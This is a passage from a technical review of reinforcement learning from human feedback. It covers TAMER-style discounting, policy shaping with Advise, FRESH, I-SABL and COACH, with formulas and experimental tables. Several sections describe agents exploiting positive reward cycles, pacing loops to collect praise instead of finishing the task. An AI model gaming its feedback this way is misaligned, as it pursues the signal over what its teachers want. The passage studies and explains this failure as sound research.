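The same example can be run without a penalty, with the agent starting on the square it steps back to. An agent that enters the goal, reappears at the start and walks forward again now earns 1 on every step. With γ at 0.9, its discounted return is 10, compared with 4.74 for stepping back and forth. A general bias towards praise also becomes harmless, because a teacher who adds the same bonus c to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), in a task that never ends. But in an episodic task, the agent collects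 more of these bonuses the longer it takes to finish.

Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this one change and 107 teachers. The discount factor no longer made much difference, except that results were worst at 1, which is a poor choice for a task without an end. At 0.99, 19 of 23 frogs reached the water five times in under 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was marginally significant (p = 0.057). Praise was also no longer associated with failure, and at discount factors of 0.9 or less, successful frogs tended to have received relatively more of it.

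### What far-sighted agents learned

If far-sighted and myopic agents can learn the route equally well, a designer might prefer the myopic kind for its simplicity, but the far-sighted kind may generalise better. A myopic agent can learn which action the teacher approves of on each square, but not what those actions are for. On a square without feedback, it can only apply what its model of approval has learned from similar squares. A far-sighted agent with a map can plan a path from an unfamiliar square to one where it predicts approval.

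Knox and Stone tested this on the frogs that had learned the task. First they started each frog from each of ten squares off the best route, some of which it might never have visited in training. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 frogs reached the water within 100 steps from all ten squares, and success was generally lower at smaller discount factors. The frogs may have differed in how much they had explored those squares, so the discount factor may not fully explain the differences in success. A frog could also pass this test by returning to the praised route and following it, without having learned where the goal was.

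In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two squares below the water, so the frog had to find another way there.

| Discount factor | Frogs that reached the water by another route |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

This is better evidence that some teachers had conveyed the goal itself, because a frog that had only memorised the route would have been stuck. But ten of the frogs at 0.99 also failed. A teacher who presses "right" for each step along the route and "wrong" for everything else conveys only the route, however far ahead the agent looks, and many teachers described using roughly this method.

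These results relied on an algorithm that could update every square on the map many times between moves. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate its updates on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone restricted a frog's updates in this way, with a discount factor of 0.99, it took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the unrestricted frog, even though the task was continuing. They suspect that the bias towards praise is responsible. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of squares near the frog, while distant squares stay at 0 because the algorithm hasn't updated them. The frog therefore lingers where it has already been, and the teacher can't comment on the squares near the goal. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone worry that a frog exploring against its teacher's wishes would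 seem unable to learn.

In a further experiment, they added a pit closer to the start than the water. The unrestricted frog again did best when the task was continuing. But in the episodic version, the restricted frog reached the water ten times more often than the unrestricted one (p = 0.04), probably because the restricted frog was worse at finding the loops. They advised using myopic learning for present applications and leaving far-sighted learning to research.

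### Praise as a message

Perhaps people create these loops by accident and would remove them if they saw the consequences. Alternatively, they may use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand it that way. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested these two explanations against each other.

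Their task used a three-by-three board. A virtual dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, going up the left side and along the top without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. The dog could also walk a six-step loop up and along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. This is a loop of the kind described earlier, with four steps a teacher might praise and two they might punish.

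In the first set of experiments, 39 people judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The six-step loop earned a total of 1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also asked participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The average rating across all moves was −0.03, so general generosity can't explain this result. Another 80 people did the same task with different labels on the scale. Feedback from 36 of the 40 who used physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a tap, created loops, as did feedback from 35 of the 40 who used only praise and scolding.

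The second set tested whether teachers would phase out the rewards as a dog improved. Thirty-seven people each taught one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. It improved, performed perfectly for two days and then walked the six-step loop. The loop still earned 0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same data, found that the loop earned the dog a net positive reward from 24 of the 37 teachers.

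With 41 new teachers and seven perfect days, the average fell to 0.19, not distinguishable from zero. This result is the weakest part of the case, because it could mean people do eventually withdraw the incentive. Ho and colleagues reply that teachers were still rewarding the steps along the path, and that anyone trying to remove the loop could have made it clearly unprofitable. The fall could also mean that people praise a step less once it is no longer news to them.

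The third set comprised three experiments, each with 180 teachers, in which the learners responded to feedback. Four of the learning algorithms maximised reward, and two treated each signal as evidence about which action was correct. The learner was a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Teachers got learners with both kinds of algorithm to keep to the path, but in all three experiments, teachers whose learners treated feedback as evidence were significantly more likely to teach the whole task (p < 0.001). The reward-maximising learners tended to stay on the path and keep receiving praise instead of going through the door.

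In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from an artificial teacher that rewarded only reaching the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards. The human teachers could have switched to that pattern when they saw the dog pacing up and down, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that the teachers cut their rewards for the steps it was exploiting. In the first experiment, they even gave slightly more reward to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

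People do manage to train real dogs and children, which Ho and colleagues take as a hint that both understand feedback as communication. A simpler possible explanation is that a tired or bored dog might go into the house anyway, whereas the simulated learners had no reason to avoid extra steps.

The results are strong evidence against treating feedback purely as reward, but they don't show that every "right" marks the correct action. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers from the first experiment by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded the dog for any step onto the path, even one that took it away from the house. An agent that treats the second group's praise as a label for correct actions would conclude that walking along the path is right in either direction.

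## Advise: feedback as a label on the action

If people praise an action to tell the agent that it was correct, the agent can treat the praise as a label on that action. In policy shaping, each piece of feedback is direct evidence about which action is right in the current state, and the agent uses that evidence when it chooses what to do. It also keeps learning from the environment reward, which the feedback does not change. Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping with an algorithm called Advise.

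The agent never includes the presses in its sums of future reward, so it can't gain from a positive reward cycle. It can still loop if the labels lead it in a circle.

### Turning presses into probabilities

Advise describes the teacher with two numbers. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. It is 1 for a teacher who never errs and 0.5 for one whose labels are no better than chance. The likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher gives feedback on an action. The agent needs an estimate of C for its calculations, but not of L.

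For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count, D, which is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose that any number of actions in a state can be right, and that each has an even chance of being right before the teacher says anything. The probability that an action is right is then

$$\frac{C^{D}}{C^{D}+(1-C)^{D}}$$

With C at 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one "wrong" gives 0.2. Only the difference between the two counts matters, because a "right" and a "wrong" for the same action cancel. For example, five "rights" and four "wrongs" have the same effect as one "right".

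In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that the teacher has exactly one correct action in mind for each state. A label on one action then also says something about the others. The weight of action a becomes

$$C^{D_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a} D_j}$$

and the agent divides each weight by their total to get probabilities. The formula is easier to read after dividing out the factor that all the weights share, which leaves (C/(1 − C)) raised to the power D. With C at 0.8, each net "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each net "wrong" divides it by 4. With C at 0.55 the multiplier is only 1.22, so it takes about seven net "rights" to match one from the better teacher.

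### Multiplying two policies

The agent's own policy comes from Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a random value for every action from these ranges and records which action has the highest value. If an action has the highest value in half the draws, the agent gives it a 50% chance of being the best. The feedback policy also gives each action a chance of being the best, so the agent multiplies each action's two chances and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent.

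Suppose the agent can go left, up or right, and C is 0.8.

| Action | Own policy | D | Weight (4 to the power D) | Feedback policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Up | 0.3 | 2 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Three presses turn a mild preference for going left into near certainty about going up. Much of this change comes from assuming that only one action is correct. Under the first formula, the same presses give a combined policy of about 0.21, 0.59 and 0.21.

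An experienced agent's own policy can outweigh the feedback. If that policy gave left a 98% chance and the other two actions 1% each, the combined policy would still favour left, at 59%. In a state with no labels, every D is 0, so the feedback policy is uniform and the combined policy equals the agent's own.

A reviewer of the paper objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even when one is unreliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy's probabilities already reflect its reliability, since a C near 0.5 makes the feedback policy almost uniform. That's right as long as both sets of probabilities reflect uncertainty accurately, but those from Bayesian Q-learning don't quite. The algorithm settles on an answer too early, and they had to adjust its exploration by hand for each game.

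### Pac-Man and Frogger

The experimenters tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5×5 board while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4×4 board with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for a win and lost 500 for a defeat and 1 for each step. The teacher was a program that looked up the best action in a list that a person had prepared. Where a state had several equally good actions, they took 10 points off all but one of them to satisfy the assumption of one correct action.

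The three rival methods all begin by converting a press into a number of points:

- Reward shaping lets the points affect the values the agent learns.
- Action biasing leaves the learned values alone and adds the points only at the moment of choosing an action.
- Control sharing sometimes hands the choice over entirely to the feedback, taking the action with the best record of presses, and otherwise lets the agent decide.

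Knox and Stone had earlier tried eight ways of combining feedback with environment reward, and the last two had consistently done best.

The scores below measure total reward over the first 300 games. An agent learning alone would score 0, and negative scores mean that the teacher made things worse. (The published table appears to have swapped the L and C values of its two middle conditions. The values here follow its column titles, which agree with the paper's text.)

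| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always given, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Always given, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
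| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Even Advise gains much less when feedback is sparse. Cutting the labels to a tenth reduced the gain from 0.77 to 0.21 in Pac-Man and from 0.45 to 0.16 in Frogger, though this was still more than a quarter of the original gain in each game. One reviewer wanted to see feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, which would be closer to what a person can manage, but the published experiments did not go below 10%.

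Advise's clearest advantage is that bad feedback did it almost no harm. With labels barely better than chance, it performed like an agent with no teacher, while all three rival methods did much worse than that in Pac-Man. But action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man when the feedback was moderately good. Griffith and colleagues think that giving the feedback more weight than its accuracy justified helped the agent there.

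The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise received the true value of C while its rivals kept settings the experimenters had tuned for perfect feedback. A further test suggests that no single setting would have been enough. In Pac-Man, making each press worth 1,000 points helped action biasing when 80% of labels were correct. It hurt badly when only 55% were correct, and the best value for a press was then 0. Whoever sets the points therefore needs to know how reliable the teacher is, which C measures.

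A real teacher's C is unknown. Griffith and colleagues tested the agent with wrong estimates of C when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent wasted most of the feedback, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. They recommend overestimating C slightly. Setting it to 1 is risky, though, because a single uncorrected "wrong" then reduces an action's probability to 0, even if the teacher gave it by mistake.

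The final test used the Frogger board with 33,360 states. Half of all actions were labeled, and 80% of the labels were correct. An agent using Advise still learned faster than one without feedback, but the three rival methods made almost no difference. In those methods, the influence of a press fades by a fixed amount at every step and runs out after 1,000 steps, while the labels in Advise don't fade. On a small board the agent will probably return to the same state before the influence runs out, but on a large one it may not. Slower fading would help the rival methods, but someone would have to find the right speed for each new game.

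### Are the counts values in disguise?

Griffith and colleagues say that Advise doesn't convert feedback into a reward or a value. One of their reviewers disagreed, arguing that subtracting "wrong" presses from "right" ones produces a number that measures how good an action looks. They answered that this number only determines how likely the agent is to choose an action, and is never combined with the values inside the learning algorithm.

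Some algebra helps here. Many agents choose actions by the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is its estimated value and τ is a "temperature" that controls how much the agent explores. Multiplying this by the feedback weight gives

$$e^{Q/\tau}\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{D} = e^{\left(Q+\tau D\ln\frac{C}{1-C}\right)/\tau}$$

The right-hand side is the softmax rule again, with a bonus added to Q. If τ is 1.5 and C is 0.8, every net "right" is worth 2.1 points. So for a softmax agent, Advise with one correct action per state is a form of action biasing, and the reviewer was right about the arithmetic. (Bayesian Q-learning doesn't use the softmax rule, so the match isn't exact for the agents in the experiments.)

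The bonus differs from reward in that it counts only in the state where the teacher gave it and doesn't raise the value of the moves that lead there. Reward shaping does raise the value of those moves. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to make each press worth a single point to stop the shaped agent from looping forever, and in Pac-Man it hopped between two neighbouring squares until the ghost approached. Action biasing avoids this problem too, but Advise adds a conversion rate between presses and points that follows from the teacher's reliability. This is a smaller advantage than the paper claims, but a useful one, judging by how the hand-set rates performed on the large board.

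### Carrying labels to new states

The table-based form of Advise doesn't generalise, because each label changes the agent's choice in only one state. The simulated teacher on the large board made up for this by giving many labels, about 250,000 over the 50,000 games if games lasted ten moves on average. Advice given in words can ease the problem, and *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) reports that an agent taking spoken advice can do better than policy shaping.

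The other solution is to replace the table of counts with a neural network that predicts labels. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) did this for two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing. The teacher watched slowed-down recordings of the agent, which reduced the need to guess which action a late press was about. They could mark an action or a whole state as good or bad, say that they weren't sure, or skip the rest of a recording. The network used the screen image to predict the probability that each action was the best one. A "good" label raised that action's probability, and a "bad" label raised the combined probability of all the others, much as in the formula for one correct action.

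A network outputs a prediction for every image, even one unlike any in its training data. FRESH therefore used ten output branches on a shared base and trained each on a different random sample of the labels. When the branches disagreed too much, the agent ignored the prediction.

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, while a standard deep reinforcement learning method scored 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH equalled the expert, scoring −4,400. The teacher gave 500 labels in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing before the agent began learning, and more while it learned. About five in six labels were "bad". In Bowling, labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, but labels on states alone weren't enough.

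With a single branch, the Bowling agent did worse than the human expert. Averaging predictions from ten branches probably helped more than rejecting doubtful predictions, since the best setting kept about 97% of the predictions about actions. Deep TAMER had also averaged about 180 in Bowling, the only game the two methods share, so predicting labels and predicting approval worked about equally well there.

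FRESH is also only partly policy shaping. It learns from labels, but it gives the agent 0.2 extra reward for taking the action the network predicts and 0.1 for reaching a state it predicts is good. This extra reward created a risk of loops, so Xiao and colleagues had to add a penalty for moments when the screen barely changed.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, kept the multiplication instead. Their algorithm, Deep Policy Shaping, trains a network to estimate y, the probability that an action is right, and allows several actions in a state to be right at once. It uses C during training. If the teacher says "right", the network's estimate implies that this label had a probability of

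$$yC + (1-y)(1-C)$$

and training adjusts the network to make the labels it received more probable. With C at 0.8, this never falls below 0.2, even if the network is sure that the action is wrong. A label that contradicts everything else therefore has limited influence, because the network can treat it as one of the teacher's mistakes. Without this correction, the penalty for confidently contradicting a label has no upper limit, and a few slips can distort the whole function.

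The test task was a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, and a table of counts would be nearly useless. A simulated teacher commented on one in ten of the first 10,000 steps, about 1,000 labels in all. The next table shows how much the labels improved total reward over training, compared with the same agent without a teacher. DQN-TAMER, the comparison method, also combines a network trained on feedback with the agent's own values, but it has no equivalent of C.

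| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, best settings | DQN-TAMER, best settings | Deep Policy Shaping, average settings | DQN-TAMER, average settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

"Best" is the best result from ten random choices of settings such as the learning rate, and "average" is the mean over a hundred such choices. The average is more relevant in practice, because a teacher can't be expected to repeat the lessons a hundred times. On average, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than the unaided agent only when every label was correct. It was also given the true value of C throughout. Still, about 1,000 labels improved its behaviour in states that had received no labels, which isn't possible with the table-based version.

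### Twenty-six human teachers

A simulated teacher gives feedback exactly as the algorithm assumes. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, whom they expected to do worse. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results came from the labels. The agents then learned the game with this fixed set of labels as a supplement. They used the first of the two formulas, which allows several right actions, with C set to 0.7.

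| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

These are averages over 1,000 games of learning. Every agent eventually mastered the boards, so the differences reflect how fast they learned. The volunteers' labels helped twice as much as the simulated teacher's on the first board and three times as much on the second.

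Cederborg and colleagues attribute this to people's open-mindedness. People accepted any sensible move, whereas the simulated teacher knew only one way of winning and marked every departure from it as bad, including moves that would have won just as well. Griffith and colleagues had hidden this problem by taking points off for the other ways of winning.

It also counts against assuming that each state has only one correct action. Suppose two moves are equally good, and the teacher has said "right" three times to one and once to the other. With C at 0.8, the formula for one correct action favours the first move by 16 to 1, only because it came up more often. The formula that allows several correct actions gives the moves probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8 of being correct. The stronger assumption lets the learner get more from each piece of feedback if it is true, but human teachers don't seem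 to follow it.

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), ten volunteers also outperformed a simulated teacher in Pac-Man, this time commenting on only about 1% of steps. The paper's explanation follows Cederborg and colleagues almost word for word, so the study is stronger evidence for the result than for the explanation. The study didn't test Advise, but action biasing and control sharing worked better with these volunteers than changing the agent's rewards or values. In Cart-Pole, a faster game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, people found it harder to give good feedback, and all the methods were only slightly better than learning without a teacher.

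### What silence means

In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves, on average. Advise ignores these silences. To test whether silence carried information, the experimenters tried treating it as "right" and as "wrong". Treating it as "right" improved learning on both boards.

They also told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Treating silence as "right" worked better in both groups, even though the second group had been told the opposite. Telling people that silence was good made their labels less useful, and the averages fell to 447 and 371. This may be because they were also told to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one, so they withheld many presses that would have helped.

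Treating silence as approval may have worked because it nudged the agent towards copying competent players. Cederborg and colleagues had played the games in the videos themselves, far more skilfully than an agent choosing at random. When they labelled every move in the videos "good", without using any human feedback, the agent did better than when they labelled every move "bad". If the videos had shown a clumsy beginner, the same rule would have reinforced a lot of mistakes.

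Other teachers mean the opposite. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour and simply withhold the treat otherwise. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of such habits. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. After judging an action correct, they stay silent with probability μ⁺, and after judging it incorrect, with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

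$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+}+\varepsilon\mu^{-}\ \text{ after a correct action, and }\ \varepsilon\mu^{+}+(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}\ \text{ after an incorrect one.}$$

A teacher who mainly gives rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so one silence lowers the probability that an action is correct from 50% to 18%. For a teacher who mainly punishes, with the two μ values swapped, one silence raises it from 50% to 82%. If the two values are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct, which is what Advise assumes.

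Volunteers, many from dog-training forums, trained a cartoon dog to chase rats that came from twelve places around the screen. They mainly rewarded the dog in 125 of 227 training sessions, gave both rewards and punishments in 93, mainly punished it in 6, and did little of either in 3. Paid workers recruited online gave both more often, in 446 of 519 sessions. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

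Since teachers' habits vary this much, the agent has to work out which kind of teacher it has. The I-SABL algorithm does this using situations where button presses have already made the right action clear. If the teacher usually stayed silent after wrong moves there, I-SABL treats silence as a sign of a wrong move elsewhere too. I-SABL generalises only the teacher's habits and nothing about the task, but this still lets the agent learn in situations where the teacher has never pressed a button.

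In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues compared I-SABL with SABL, a simpler version that assumed equal μ values and so ignored silence. Most of the teachers had experience training dogs. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, so interpreting these teachers' silence helped a great deal. It would presumably help less with the paid workers, who were silent less selectively.

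An earlier experiment in the same project compared SABL with two agents that treated presses as reward. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, while the other two learned it in 17% and 19%. Treating presses as labels probably explains the gap. Learning from silence can't explain it, because SABL ignored silence. However, SABL also counted only the last press after each move, which let people correct a mistake, while the other two agents added up all the presses.

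Loftin and colleagues could also measure how often people pressed the wrong button, since every move had an obvious right answer. Volunteers did so 8.5% of the time, and paid workers in one study did so 3.4% of the time. These rates correspond to a C of about 0.92 and 0.97 in Advise, well above the 0.7 and 0.8 in the Pac-Man experiments. C would surely be lower on a task where the right move is hard to see.

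### Labels that go out of date

Advise counts every label for as long as the agent runs, which assumes that a right action stays right. But good teachers deliberately change which actions they call right. As one of Griffith's reviewers pointed out, a psychologist who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it.

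Suppose an agent next to the chain has earned three "rights" for staying there. With C at 0.8, staying has a weight of 64, and pulling, which it has never tried, has a weight of 1. If the teacher now stops labelling staying, its weight doesn't change. The agent needs four "rights" for pulling before it prefers to pull, or some "wrongs" for staying, which the teacher recently praised. Griffith and colleagues answered that the labels only guide exploration, and that the environment reward should take over once the teacher stops. For that to work, the task has to reward pulling, and the agent has to pull often enough to discover the reward, despite odds of 64 to 1 against pulling.

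## COACH: feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour

Professional trainers deliberately stop rewarding a rat for standing near the chain, and untrained people seem to do something similar without planning to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people may praise or punish the same step depending on how the learner behaved before. They then built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats each press as a judgement of whether a step was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour.

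### One step, three verdicts

In their experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each worker was told at the start whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as "scolding" and "treats".

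The experimenters had scripted the dogs' behaviour. Each dog walked to the goal three times, behaving as described on the first two walks. On the third, every dog took the "alright" route, so all the workers judged the same first step.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on that step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers whose dogs had improved differed significantly from both other groups (p < 0.01), which didn't differ from each other. Fatigue could explain why teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but not why, after two short walks, one group praised the same step that the others punished. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and telling workers in advance how good their dog was may have increased the effect.

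This is a problem for any method that stores a press as a fixed fact about an action in a state. If a teacher gives a step +10 early in training and −18 later, a model of approval fitted to both will predict −4, which is wrong for both moments. In Advise, an early "right" and a later "wrong" cancel out, as if one had been a mistake, although the teacher meant both.

Ji and Chen suspected the same cause for the inconsistent ratings in their data. In a search task, for example, a teacher may reward an agent for exploring at first, then penalise it for still exploring later. Ratings of similar behaviour varied clearly in the two maze games and less in bowling, where there is little to explore. But their plots don't show when each rating was given, so some of the variation could be noise.

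### Why the advantage fits

The advantage compares an action with the agent's current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the rat has three possible actions, each of which ends the trial: wandering off (worth 0 points), staying by the chain (5) and pulling it (10).

| Stage of training | Chance of wandering, staying, pulling | Value of the state | Advantage of wandering | Advantage of staying | Advantage of pulling |
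|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Halfway | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Expert | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

Staying by the chain is always worth 5 points, but a teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will praise a beginner for it and punish an expert. The feedback changes from praise to punishment when the value of the state under the learner's current policy rises above 5.

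MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this matches three habits of skilled animal trainers. They praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, give stronger signals for bigger changes, and reward a second-best action only while it is still an improvement. (The paper calls the last habit "policy shaping", but it has nothing to do with the method that Advise uses, and the term keeps its earlier meaning below.)

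Advantage feedback also removes positive reward cycles. In every row of the table, the three advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the rat takes each action. An agent therefore can't collect net praise by repeating a habit, because the feedback compares each action with the agent's current behaviour.

Real feedback fits this pattern only partly. A dog that had taken the alright route twice and took it again was neither improving nor getting worse, so the advantage of its step was 0, but the workers gave it −18.3, harsher than the mean for dogs that had got worse. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, the six-step loop also still earned net positive feedback after two days of perfect behaviour. Advantage feedback would have prevented this. People seem to judge an action partly against what the learner usually does and partly against what they want it to do.

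### The teacher as critic

COACH adapts a standard family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. The critic estimates values and uses them to calculate how much better or worse each step went than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage. COACH removes the critic and uses the teacher's feedback, f, in place of that estimate:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

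Here π(s,a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and its gradient, ∇π, is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. The agent updates likely actions more often because it takes them more often, and dividing by π compensates for this.

Suppose the beginner rat uses the softmax rule with one adjustable preference per action, a temperature of 1 and an α of 0.1. If the rat stays by the chain and the teacher gives feedback of +4.25, the probability of staying rises from 5% to about 10%, and the probability of wandering off falls from 90% to about 83%.

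COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in the state. Setting it to the value of the state gives the advantage. Because v(s) is free, a generous teacher who adds the same bonus to every action does no harm on average.

Binary feedback can also meet this condition, because the condition applies only to the average feedback. For example, if the teacher presses "right" on 92.5% of the beginner's pulls and 42.5% of its stays, and "wrong" on 7.5% of its wanderings, the average signals are the advantages divided by 10. This scaling has the same effect as a smaller step size. A teacher who presses "right" once for every improvement, however small, doesn't meet the condition. Few people could control their presses as precisely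 as the example requires, so the proof applies to an ideal teacher.

### Spreading a press over earlier steps

When the teacher is silent, f is 0 and the policy stays as it is. Sparse feedback therefore does no damage, but learning is slow if each press affects only one action. COACH uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time. At each step, the agent updates the trace, e, and then the policy:

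$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The delay d, in steps, allows for the teacher's reaction time, and λ sets how slowly the trace fades. With 33-millisecond steps and λ = 0.95, an action loses half its credit in about 0.45 seconds.

A long trace weakens the protection against generous teachers. It credits each action with all the presses that follow, including bonuses, so an action that delays the end of the task can look good because more bonuses follow it. True advantages don't cause this problem because they average to zero.

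MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH with simulated feedback on a grid where the agent had to walk around a row of forbidden squares to reach the goal. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| Praise for each correct action | Fell into loops | Best | Nearly as good |
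| Advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH was the only one of the three algorithms that could learn from every kind of feedback, although it needed an eligibility trace to learn from the task reward. The simulated teacher calculated each advantage exactly from the agent's policy, which a person can't do.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can settle on the wrong policy when feedback isn't an advantage, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In the paper's example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it learns to go left regardless. Shah and colleagues' version, Episodic COACH, multiplies the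 update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges when the feedback is the task's reward, the advantage, or 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong".

The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that following the teacher's target policy earns the infinite sum 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. If the task ends at the goal and γ is high, the agent can still fall into the positive reward cycle described earlier, stepping back and forth instead of finishing.

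### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot went forward, went backward, turned left, turned right or did nothing. The teacher, one of the paper's co-authors, gave feedback using a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. Several quick presses added up to a larger signal. As in most TAMER experiments, people designed the features, which recorded roughly where a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top appeared in the camera image, and how close they were.

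The robot learned five behaviours with the same settings, each in under two minutes including the time to check it:

- Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Turn away from the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Follow the ball.
- Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Go to the cylinder.

For the fourth behaviour, the teacher trained the robot to approach an object and then turn away, working with each object separately. When both objects were present, the robot moved back and forth between them without further training.

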